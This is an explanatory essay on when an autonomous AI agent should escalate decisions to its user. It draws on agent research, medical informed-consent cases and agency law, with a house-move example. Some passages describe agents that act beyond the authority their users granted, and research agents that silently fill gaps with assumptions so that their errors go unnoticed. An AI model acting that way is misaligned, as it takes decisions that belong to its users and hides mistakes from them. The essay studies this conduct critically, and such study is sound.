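# Which decisions should an autonomous agent escalate to its user

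## What does it mean for an agent to escalate a decision?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools on a person's behalf. A chatbot can draft a letter to a removal company, while an agent can also send it, agree a price and pay the bill. There is no generally agreed definition, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a workable one, which counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The user is the person who gave the agent its task and in whose name it acts, whom lawyers call the principal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "user" more broadly, for any person or AI system that makes the initial request, since one agent can call on another. Here the user is always a human, because the question is what a person should get to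 decide.

To escalate a decision is to stop before acting and hand the decision to the user. Engineers often use the word more broadly. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an escalation pauses the agent, sends the decision to a higher authority (a human, a more authorised agent or some outside procedure) and lets work resume only once that authority answers. If the agent sends a message and carries on without waiting, the message is a notification. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) uses "escalation" to mean that an agent finds it is unlikely to succeed and passes control to a stronger model. The stronger model may well have the skill that the weaker one lacked, but it has no more permission from the user.

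DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every action contains an implicit choice not to escalate. Each time an agent calls a tool or commits a change, it goes ahead when it could have asked the user first.

Software can force an agent to stop and ask, so that the agent doesn't choose when to escalate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that, on several plans, the company has since replaced those prompts by default with an automated check for destructive or irreversible actions. Unless every action requires approval, someone or something has to judge which ones do. Feng and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the user is an "approver", whom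 the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action, but they leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential.

### One request, many decisions

A user's request leaves many decisions open. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, whether it must come back for the user's consent (and if so, when and how often), or whether it may hand parts of the work to others. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts such cases with ordinary consent, where a person agrees to one action and the consent ends once somebody carries it out. With an agent, a single high-level task can lead to many smaller actions across several services, none of which the user specifically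 agreed to.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context do not determine a single sequence of actions. For example, "Book the usual movers" is underspecified unless the agent can see which company the user means, such as from last year's invoice.

Speakers rely on shared context and expect listeners to infer unstated constraints, as Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) observe in *Implicit Intelligence*. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and compared the first and last versions of questions the researchers had rephrased. In 176 pairs, the last version added something. The first version had lacked a limit of scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of these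 pairs, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The sample is small and errands differ from research questions, but someone moving house can just as easily forget to mention a date or a budget.

Wen and colleagues found that three research agents tended to fill such gaps with assumptions from their training instead of asking, which is more worrying than the gaps themselves. They took questions from three existing test sets, removed or blurred the same kinds of detail, and gave the agents both the full and the stripped versions. The answers to the stripped versions covered less of what the full questions called for, but their citations supported their claims about as well as those in the answers to the full versions, so a wrong assumption may leave no flaw that a user would notice.

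A house move makes a convenient example, and it will serve for the rest of the discussion. A user with a busy week types "sort out my house move" to an agent that can reach their email, calendar, documents and bank account. In the course of the job the agent meets five decisions:

- The movers offer a morning or an afternoon slot, and the agent could pick the morning.
- A firm with better reviews costs $20 more than the cheapest one.
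- The letting agent for the new home (a human agent, who handles the rental) wants a copy of the user's bank statement.
- The broadband contract at the old address needs cancelling, and it may carry an exit fee.
- The old landlord proposes to keep part of the deposit and asks the user to accept the deduction.

All five are in some sense part of the move, and the request mentions none of them. There are dozens more, from the number of boxes to the insurance on the piano.

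The agent is technically able to do all five things, but that does not show that it has the authority, meaning the user's permission, to do them. In current software, an agent can easily have the ability without the authority. Fortune (2026) describes how an application that a user approved weeks ago may still hold a valid access token, the digital pass that opens an account, and how that token can permit a purchase today whatever the user's current instruction is. Similarly, an agent that manages someone's affairs may already have access to financial records, as Stanford HAI notes, so nothing technical would stop it from sending the bank statement to the letting agent. With the deposit, the limits of authority can have legal effect. Tech Policy Press explains that under European law, an AI agent's acceptance of an offer binds the user only within the authority that the user granted, with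 an exception where the agent appeared to have that authority. The user and the landlord might later dispute whether "sort out my house move" grants authority to give up part of a deposit.

### Five possible responses

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short test scenarios, allows an agent four responses to a decision: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. A useful addition is to act and report afterwards.

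The agent could cancel the broadband contract and move on to the next job, or cancel it and tell the user that evening, stating the fee. It could also state the fee and ask for permission before cancelling, or ask for a fact, such as the day the user hands back the keys. Refusal is harder to imagine here, because Pochampally reserves it for actions the agent should not take for some reason other than missing permission or information, most obviously because they are harmful. It would come up if the user told the agent to alter the figures on the bank statement before sending it.

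Reporting afterwards is distinct from acting silently because it tells the user what the agent did. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues say an agent should convey what it is about to do before acting, and afterwards whether it reached the goal and caused any side effects. The value of a report after the fact depends on what the user can still change. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. If the agent moves an image to the Trash, the user can read the report and recover the image within 30 days, but if the agent deletes it permanently, the report only tells the user that it is gone.

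An agent can also report something without acting on it. For example, in its document on how Claude models should behave, Anthropic says that a model asked to fix one bug should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them.

### Permission and information

An agent can ask its user for information, such as which of two identically named files the user means, or for permission, such as whether it may permanently delete a file. It could need permission even if it had all the facts. Both requests appear to the user as questions, and many tests of AI systems score them alike.

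Pochampally had models work through tasks in a sandbox of simulated tools. Whenever a model ended its turn with a question, it received a plain approval telling it to go ahead. In 120 of the 227 exchanges, the model had asked a simple permission question, and it then acted in 117 of those (97.5%). The share fell to 75% where the question had also requested information, to 65% where the model had offered an alternative, and to 33% where it had asked about timing. Approval alone doesn't settle a question such as whether a van should come on Tuesday or Thursday. The 75% may also include cases where the model asked for a fact, received only approval, and supplied the fact itself before acting.

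*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authority, builds the same distinction into its simulated user. The simulated user restates its aim in one sentence when an agent asks what it wants, and refuses when the agent asks to do something outside its authority. The simulated user is also busy, does not watch the agent work, and never warns the agent about a forbidden action unless the agent brings it up. Many real users are probably like this, so an agent that does not ask will not find out that an action is forbidden.

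An agent can find some facts without asking the user. Wen and colleagues note that it has to work out whether further searching could settle its uncertainty or only the user can. The agent can probably find the exit fee in the broadband contract. The contract won't show whether the user minds paying it, although an old email might give a hint.

A request for a fact can hide a decision the user hasn't made. An agent that asks "What date should the broadband end?" assumes the user has agreed to cancel. The user may answer "the 14th" without ever having heard of the cancellation fee.

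In practice, the line between asking for information and asking for permission can be unclear. When three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios, they agreed more closely on whether the agent should act at all than on which of the four responses was right (0.54 against 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Anthropic had its own model classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Clarifying a vague request made up 13%, asking for missing credentials or access 12%, and seeking approval 11%. A request for a password asks for both information and permission, because the user gives the agent access by supplying the password. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, so the mix could be quite different for errands such as a house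 move.

### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent under-escalates when it acts without asking and should have asked, and over-escalates when it asks about something it should have handled itself. The harm from under-escalation is usually easy to see afterwards, such as a fee on the bill or a document in the wrong inbox. The harm from over-escalation builds up gradually. Each question takes a minute, the morning slot may go to someone else while the agent waits, and by the twentieth question the user might as well have organised the move alone. Kolt makes the general point about human agents, whom a principal can control only so far before delegating stops being worth the trouble. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but counts checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault.

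Reducing one error tends to increase the other. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, the agent predicts what the human would choose, estimates the probability that its prediction is right, and escalates whenever that estimate falls below a threshold. Suppose a cautious developer raises the threshold from 70% to 90%. The agent now also escalates decisions that it rates between those figures. If it rates ten decisions at 80% and its estimates are accurate, it would have got two wrong and eight right. Escalating all ten prevents the two mistakes but gives the user eight needless questions to answer.

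The trade-off holds for an agent with a given ability to tell safe guesses from risky ones. An agent that is better at telling them apart can make both errors less often. The ten models that Pochampally compared do not all fall on a single trade-off curve, since GPT-OSS-20B made both errors more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for authority. It works well for information questions, which the agent asks to avoid a wrong guess. But an agent might be 99% sure that its user would accept the landlord's deduction and still have no authority to accept it, because predicting the user's consent isn't the same as having it.

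### Why consent law is a natural place to look

Doctors and lawyers have long had to decide what to take back to patients and clients who cannot follow every step. A surgeon does not discuss each stitch, and a solicitor does not forward every email. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents are not ready* that people can trust human agents they cannot fully oversee because the law imposes duties of loyalty and holds those agents to account, and that users bring similar expectations to AI agents. Informed consent deals with the narrower question of what must go back to the person concerned. According to Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, its original purpose was to let patients understand their options and the important risks well enough to choose in line with their own values. The legal doctrine therefore depends on what is material, meaning important enough to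 affect the decision. Under one version of the test, given in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), information is material if it would matter to a reasonable patient. The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because a patient typically discusses one operation before it begins, while an agent arranging a house move meets decisions one by one, several of them unforeseeable when the user typed the request. Still, courts have had to decide in actual disputes which matters a professional could settle alone and which belonged to the patient or client.

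## What must a doctor tell a patient before acting?

Except in an emergency, a doctor who operates without any consent commits battery, or unlawful touching. Disputes about disclosure usually arise when a patient agrees to an operation and later complains that the doctor left something out. The High Court of Australia explained in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) that, for the purposes of battery, patients have consented once they know in broad terms what the doctor is going to do. A patient who knew that much but wasn't told about a risk has to sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. An agent can make either mistake, by cancelling the user's broadband without asking or by asking whether to cancel it without mentioning the exit fee.

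Courts have used three standards to decide whether a doctor was negligent in not telling a patient something. Under the professional standard, a doctor must tell the patient what competent doctors would tell. Under the reasonable-person standard, the doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and under the individual (or subjective) standard, what this particular patient would find significant. The last two standards define what is material to the patient's decision. The professional standard doesn't consider materiality, so a doctor could lawfully withhold a fact that mattered enormously to the patient if enough respectable colleagues would have done the same.

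### What other doctors would say

English lawyers call the professional standard the Bolam test, after *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, suffered serious fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had not given him a muscle relaxant or warned him that bones could break. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to do either. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

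This rule is sensible for the relaxant, since competent doctors can reach different conclusions about treatment and a court is badly placed to choose between them. The rule less obviously suits the missing warning. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered this question in *Sidaway v Board of Governors of the Bethlem Royal Hospital* (1985). Mrs Sidaway had spinal surgery to relieve pain in her neck, shoulder and arm. The operation carried a 1 to 2% risk of damage to the spinal column and nerve roots, and it left her severely disabled. Her claim was bound to fail because she had no reliable evidence that the surgeon had given no warning, but the Lords still discussed what he should have told her.

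The judges in *Sidaway* disagreed about what doctors must disclose, as the UK Supreme Court later explained in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Lord Diplock applied the Bolam test in full. He thought that choosing which risks to mention took as much professional skill as the rest of a doctor's work, and that mentioning a risk, if it had any effect, could only put patients off treatment they needed. Lord Bridge mostly agreed, but would let a judge overrule the profession where a warning, such as one about a 10% risk of a stroke, was so obviously necessary to an informed choice that no reasonably prudent doctor would omit it. Lord Templeman wanted patients to have enough information for a balanced judgment. Lord Scarman began from the patient's right to decide, and concluded that doctors must disclose every risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant.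 *R.I.P. Sidaway*, a commentary in the *Medical Law Review*, recalls that some confusion was understandable among lawyers on both sides, though those who defended doctors were probably more comfortable with the result.

### What a reasonable patient would want to know

Lord Scarman drew on an American case, the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had severe pain between his shoulder blades. Dr Spence, a neurosurgeon, told him he needed a laminectomy, an operation that removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury didn't object or ask what it involved. His mother asked whether it was serious, and Spence said it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Years later he still walked on crutches. At the trial Spence put the risk of paralysis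 from a laminectomy at about 1%, even without a fall, and said he did not mention it because patients might refuse surgery they needed.

The judges rejected medical custom as the measure of what Spence should have said. They held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in what the doctor knows, or should know, to be the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding on the treatment. A risk can be material even if it wouldn't have made the patient refuse. The test also covers a "cluster of risks", because a patient who would accept each of two dangers separately may not accept both together. Doctors need not mention risks that everyone knows about, such as infection after any operation, or risks the patient has already discovered.

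In the same opinion, the D.C. Circuit conceded that the individual standard would be best for patients, but rejected it because doctors would have to guess what mattered to each patient, which they could hardly know. The judges were also wary of hindsight. To win damages, a patient must show that a warning would have changed the decision, and someone paralysed by the operation can hardly give a detached answer. The judges therefore made this test objective too, basing it on what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. They ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether a 1% chance of paralysis called for a warning.

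In *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada made clear that a reasonable person "in the patient's position" need not be an average person. John Reibl was about a year and a half from earning a lifetime pension when he had an operation to clear an artery in his neck and suffered a stroke that left him partly paralysed. In a passage that the legal research company Alexi reproduces, Chief Justice Laskin included the pension among the facts that a reasonable person in Reibl's position would weigh, along with the absence of any emergency and the contrast between a grave risk now and a stroke at some unknown date without surgery. Waiting eighteen months might have been the better choice for Reibl even if it was medically worse, but a surgeon who considered only the artery could not have known that.

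### What this patient would want to know

Seven years after *Canterbury*, the Oklahoma Supreme Court rejected the reasonable-person test in *Scott v. Bradford* (1979). Norma Jo Scott had signed a routine consent form and had her womb removed because of fibroid tumours. The operation left her with a hole between the bladder and the vagina, which took three further operations to repair. She said she would have refused the surgery if she had known the risks.

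The majority held that a risk is material if it "would be likely to affect patient's decision", with no mention of a reasonable person. Their main reason concerned causation. Suppose a patient would have declined treatment after a proper warning, but most sensible people would have gone ahead. Under the *Canterbury* rule she gets nothing, although the doctor took away a decision that was hers to make, reasonable or not. The majority preferred to let the jury judge whether she was telling the truth about what she would have decided. They admitted that this might expose doctors to claims shaped by hindsight, but answered that a careful doctor can avoid the problem by informing every patient properly.

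That answer assumes that the doctor can tell beforehand what this patient would care about. The *Canterbury* judges doubted that doctors could, and the opinion in Mrs Scott's case gives little guidance on how to do it. Four of the nine judges would have kept the *Canterbury* test. Mrs Scott herself lost, because the instructions to her jury had been adequate and the new rule applied only to later cases. The decision has lasted, though. In *Allen v Harrison* (2016), the Oklahoma Supreme Court still began from the decision's premise that each person is "his own master".

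Maree Whitaker's case in Australia shows how a patient's particular concerns can count without the doctor having to guess them. An injury at the age of nine had left her almost blind in the right eye. Nearly forty years later a surgeon, Christopher Rogers, offered to operate on it to improve its appearance and probably its sight. After the operation she developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that spreads to the other eye, and lost the sight in her good eye. This happens about once in 14,000 such operations, perhaps slightly more often after an injury like hers. Rogers testified that it had not occurred to him to mention the risk.

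Mrs Whitaker had questioned her surgeon "incessantly" about complications. The day before the operation, she asked whether something could cover her good eye so that nothing would happen to it. She never asked whether surgery on one eye could harm the other, and a number of reputable doctors testified that he needed to warn her only if she had asked that exact question. The High Court of Australia found this view curious. It kept the reasonable-person test but added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. The court upheld her damages of $808,564.38.

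In 2015 the UK Supreme Court replaced the Bolam test for warnings with the Australian test. The case concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10% chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders stick. Mrs Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but Dr McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia or offer a caesarean. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he lost oxygen during the twelve minutes Dr McLellan took to free him. The resulting brain damage caused cerebral palsy.

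Under the test in *Montgomery*, a risk is material if either of two conditions holds:

- a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant; or
- the doctor knows, or ought reasonably to know, that this particular patient would probably find it significant.

Doctors must take reasonable care that the patient knows of any material risk in the treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk can be material because of a particular patient's concerns, but only if the doctor knew of those concerns or should have noticed them. This is narrower than the individual standard in *Scott*. A patient with an unusual fear that she never shows would have a claim in Oklahoma but probably not in London. An AI agent may have years of its user's emails to draw on, and which rule suits it is a separate question.

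### Why courts stopped leaving the choice to doctors

Dr Spence and Dr McLellan gave almost the same reason for not telling patients about a risk. Spence feared that many patients would refuse surgery. McLellan said that if she mentioned shoulder dystocia, every diabetic patient would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in mothers' interests. Both doctors withheld the risk because they expected it to change the patient's decision, which is close to what makes a risk material. The judges in *Montgomery* therefore treated McLellan's evidence as support for the patient's case. Lady Hale, in a separate opinion, added that McLellan's view looked like a judgment that giving birth naturally was in some way morally better, rather than a purely medical judgment.

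The Australian and British judges both separated the medical question of how often a complication occurs from the question of whether the patient would want to weigh that risk. The second question isn't medical, because the answer depends on such things as how much she values a long life against freedom from pain, or what she needs her hands for at work. The judges in *Montgomery* concluded that a doctor can't form an objective medical view of these matters and so can't pick the "right" answer on the patient's behalf.

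Medical custom was also a less reliable guide than it appeared. The D.C. Circuit doubted whether doctors had any common practice about what to tell patients. Where many of them said nothing, a witness could present that silence as a custom, or present a personal opinion as the profession's. The judges in *Montgomery* added that while differences over surgical technique may reflect different schools of medical thought, doctors may differ over how much to tell patients only because some respect their patients more than others do. The Bolam test would protect all of these doctors equally.

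The patients who most need a warning are those who know too little to ask for it, and even well-informed patients can feel too intimidated to ask. Lord Diplock thought that anyone who wanted to know more would ask and get answers. But Mrs Montgomery, who had a degree in molecular biology and whose mother and sister were both doctors, testified that she was "not arrogant enough to demand" a caesarean. The lower courts had held that her worries were too general to trigger a duty to explain. Like a patient who knows too little to ask about a risk, a user who has never heard of exit fees is unlikely to ask an agent about them.

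Letting the professional decide privately whether a matter is worth raising also means that nobody else can catch a mistake. Dr McLellan would have offered Mrs Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9, but she had ignored the scan's margin of error of 10% either way and had worked out the weight for a date five days before the planned delivery. She later accepted that the correct figure was over her own threshold. Mrs Montgomery could not have questioned the estimate, because she did not know that the offer of a caesarean depended on it.

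Society had also changed, since patients could read about treatments online and in leaflets, and British law had come to treat them as holders of rights. The UK Supreme Court also answered several objections. It said that patients who would rather trust their doctor may say so, and that even though consultations are short, a legal duty makes hurried doctors pause. The judges admitted that outcomes in court would be harder to predict without the Bolam test, but accepted this in order to protect patients from risks they would have declined. The reply about time is the least convincing, because a duty to talk does not lengthen the appointment and the judges offered no evidence on what doctors would leave out to make room.

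### What professionals still decide

The UK Supreme Court limited what a doctor must raise with a patient in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, considered anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen inappropriate and didn't mention them to him. He was not in pain when she examined him, and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after going home, and his family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option.

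The judges unanimously disagreed. Doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives, but which alternatives are reasonable is a matter of professional judgment, so the Bolam test applies to that step. The court's summary gives the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If the doctor decides that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling out the other six, she need not mention those six. She must describe all four that remain, not just the one she prefers, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks. She must also describe the option of no treatment if that is reasonable.

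The family's lawyers objected that letting doctors choose which treatments to list undermines the patient's right to choose, since it gives doctors control over much of the decision. The UK Supreme Court replied that otherwise doctors would have to present treatments they thought clinically wrong, and would feel pressure to list everything to avoid being sued. The judges agreed with the British Medical Association that too much information may be as unhelpful as too little.

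Both sides have a point, and much depends on why the doctor leaves an option out. Dr Labinjoh's reasons were clinical. A doctor who left out a treatment because it was expensive, or because patients tended to choose it too readily, would be making the kind of judgment that *Montgomery* reserved for patients. An agent that compares removal firms also has to discard most of them before it asks the user anything. It can drop a firm that has no van on the day without asking, but if it drops one for charging $20 more, it is making a choice about the user's money. There is also no established profession of AI agents yet whose responsible opinion could show that the shortlist was sound.

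### How likely and how bad

Mrs Whitaker's surgeon had to mention a risk of 1 in 14,000. The judges in *Canterbury* wrote that a very small chance of death or serious disablement may well be significant, and that the severity of a harm counts along with its frequency. The table lists the earlier American cases they collected in a footnote with the cases described above, starting with the most likely harm.

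| Harm | Chance | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocia during birth | 9–10% | Doctor should have warned | UK Supreme Court |
| Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Doctor should have warned | D.C. Circuit |
| Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Doctor not liable | D.C. Circuit |
| Loss of hearing | 1% | Doctor should have warned | D.C. Circuit |
| Paralysis after back surgery | about 1% | Left to the jury | D.C. Circuit |
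| Perforation of the gullet | 1 in 500 to 1 in 250 | Doctor not liable | D.C. Circuit |
| Loss of sight in the only good eye | 1 in 14,000 | Doctor should have warned | High Court of Australia |
| Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable | D.C. Circuit |

No single risk cut-off fits these results. The comparison is rough, because the decisions come from different courts and a doctor can escape liability for reasons unrelated to materiality. Still, the risk in one eye case was more than two hundred times the risk in the other, and the doctor was held liable over the smaller one. Mrs Whitaker, the patient in that case, had one working eye and had made her worry plain, and the operation was optional.

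The UK Supreme Court concluded that whether a risk is material cannot be reduced to percentages. The court said it depends not only on the size of the risk but also on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, what the alternatives are, and what risks those carry. In Mrs Montgomery's case the alternative was decisive, because a caesarean would have avoided nearly all the risk of grave injury to the baby at very little risk to her. The risk to the baby was small, about 1 in 500 for nerve damage to the arm and less than 1 in 1,000 for brain damage or death.

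American securities law reached a similar idea from companies' duty to tell investors the truth. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), shareholders had to vote on selling their company's assets to a firm that already held a third of its voting shares. One shareholder complained that the document asking for their votes had left out facts about the buyer's influence. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The US Supreme Court thought this bar too low. Almost anything might matter to somebody, and managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", which would hardly help them decide. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not have changed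 the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information that the shareholder has.

The change from "might" to "would" matters for medicine too. The *Canterbury* judges wrote at one point that doctors must reveal all risks "potentially affecting the decision", which is close to the "might" standard that the US Supreme Court rejected four years later. Their formal test, however, covers what a reasonable person would be likely to find significant. Medical cases probably prompt judges to worry less about excessive disclosure. A patient can sue over an undisclosed risk only if it occurs and causes injury, so the patients who reach court are those who were told too little. Patients who were told so much that they missed the important part have no obvious claim.

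*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with an event that might never happen, a merger. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, when it was. Shareholders who sold after the first denial, and so missed the higher merger price, sued. The company argued that talks become material only once the two sides have agreed on the deal's price and structure. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing its probability against its anticipated magnitude. Board resolutions and instructions to bankers are evidence of the probability, and the size of the two companies and the likely premium on the shares are evidence of the magnitude. The Court also refused to assume that investors were too simple to understand that merger talks may fail.

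Balancing factors can give a different answer from multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. A certain exit fee of $200 and a 1% chance of losing a $20,000 deposit have the same expected cost, but someone with few savings could worry much more about the deposit. The medical judges' longer list of factors can account for that difference.

### When a doctor may act or stay silent

A doctor may treat a patient without consent in some emergencies. The D.C. Circuit required that the patient be unconscious or otherwise unable to consent, and that the harm from waiting be imminent and outweigh the harm threatened by the treatment. Even then, the doctor should try to reach a relative if there is time. Urgency alone is not enough, because a conscious patient with a burst appendix can still refuse treatment.

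Patients may also waive the information. The judges in *Montgomery* compared this to ignoring the leaflet in a box of medicine, and said a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not hear about them. The wish has to come from the patient, so Mrs Montgomery's failure to ask about specific risks did not count as a waiver. A patient who declines the details still agrees to a particular treatment, so a waiver is narrower than permission given in advance for a whole class of future decisions.

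Under the therapeutic privilege, a doctor may withhold a risk if hearing about it would itself harm the patient. Courts have been wary of this exception because a broad version would leave little of the duty to disclose. The court in *Canterbury* limited it to cases such as a patient who would become too distraught to decide rationally, and held that doctors may not stay silent merely because the truth might lead the patient to refuse. Under *Montgomery*, the privilege applies only if disclosure would be "seriously detrimental" to the patient's health. The Oklahoma Supreme Court was more permissive in *Scott*, where the majority allowed silence if disclosure would alarm an apprehensive patient. That fits poorly with their insistence that each patient is the judge of her own choices. Justice Gaudron, in a separate opinion in *Rogers*, saw no basis for the privilege except in emergencies and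 for patients who cannot take in or properly evaluate the information. American courts require the doctor to prove that the privilege applies, since the doctor usually has whatever evidence exists.

### What makes consent valid

Disclosure is only one of the conditions for valid consent. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress break informed consent into elements that most writers on medical ethics now use in some form. Four of them concern the patient's position before the decision:

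- **Capacity:** the patient is able to make this decision.
- **Disclosure:** the patient has received the material information.
- **Understanding:** the patient has grasped it.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody is coercing or manipulating the patient.

The patient must then actually decide, and authorise the doctor to go ahead.

The conditions can fail separately. A doctor may disclose every risk in terms the patient cannot follow. The judges in *Montgomery* said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding" patients with technical information or by routinely demanding a signature, and they described the duty as a dialogue. A patient can also understand fully and still have no real choice, if the doctor has made refusal seem foolish or ungrateful. The General Medical Council guidance that the judges relied on lets doctors recommend an option but not put pressure on patients to accept it.

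Ruth Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two senses of informed consent. In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. In the second, it is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, typically a signed form. Either can exist without the other. A mature fifteen-year-old may authorise an operation in the first sense while the hospital's rules treat the consent as invalid, and an adult may sign a form that she has not read. In *Canterbury*, the patient's mother travelled to Washington for her son's surgery and signed the hospital's consent form when she arrived, after the operation was over.

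## Which decisions must a lawyer or other human agent take back to the client?

Someone who hires an estate agent to sell a house, or a lawyer to run a lawsuit, hands over a whole job, and nobody knows at the start everything it will involve. The first question in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, is therefore which acts the client authorised. Most disputes in medical law instead concern what the doctor should have said beforehand, because a patient usually consents to one operation. An AI agent told to "sort out my house move" is in much the same position as the estate agent or lawyer.

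The usual American reference on agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the Restatement, though it isn't a statute. According to the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other accepts.

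### What the client has authorised

Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, a human agent has authority to do what the client's words or conduct call for or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the client's objectives. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the client's expense even though nobody mentioned it.

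A human agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the client when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the client means by a phrase, the agent should follow that meaning, even if most people would read the phrase differently. Otherwise the agent should read it as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to "get rid of the old sofa". If earlier messages show that the user means giving it to a brother, the agent should not book a rubbish collection. A human agent who reasonably misreads a vague instruction still acts with authority, so the client bears some of the risk of being vague.

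Agency law also requires more than a prediction that the client would consent. Under section 2.01, the agent's belief that the client wants something done must accord with what the client has conveyed to the agent. Knowing that a user always gives in to landlords could help an AI agent interpret an instruction about the deposit, but the agent would still need the instruction.

Open Casebook also describes a client, Paul, who hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, but the seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school and slips in a clause that sends any claim over the old bullying to private arbitration. Adam has no authority to accept that clause, because giving up the right to a trial over something unrelated is not part of buying books. The example resembles *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer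 signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. AI agents will often meet this problem, since online forms bundle many terms behind a single button. Accepting a removal firm's ordinary terms is probably incidental to hiring it, but accepting an unrelated waiver in the same document is not.

Under section 3.09, authority also ends, even if the client says nothing, once the human agent should conclude from the circumstances that the client would no longer agree. If an agent told to book a moving van learns from an email that the new home is no longer available, it should not book the van, even though nobody has withdrawn the instruction.

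Clients sometimes give vague instructions on purpose. Kolt cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who observes that a client may expect a trained human agent to judge better on the spot, or may find it impossible to list every contingency in advance. Human agents may fill such gaps, but not in ways that benefit themselves at the client's expense. Sometimes they must ask the client what the instructions meant. Kolt does not give a rule for when that duty arises.

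### What the client must hear about

Section 8.09 requires human agents to stay within their authority and follow lawful instructions. Section 8.11 adds a separate duty to make a reasonable effort to give the client facts that the agents know or should know, if they have reason to know that the client would want the facts or if the facts are material to their duties. The client can say that they don't want to hear such facts, and human agents need not break a stronger duty to somebody else to pass them on. Like the test in *Montgomery*, the rule can cover a fact that matters only to this particular client, as long as the human agent has reason to know that it does.

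The duty applies even when the human agent needs no further permission. Suppose a user approves a removal firm, and the day before the move the AI agent reads that the firm has lost its insurance. Going ahead would still be authorised on a literal reading of the instruction, but the user would want to know about the lost insurance.

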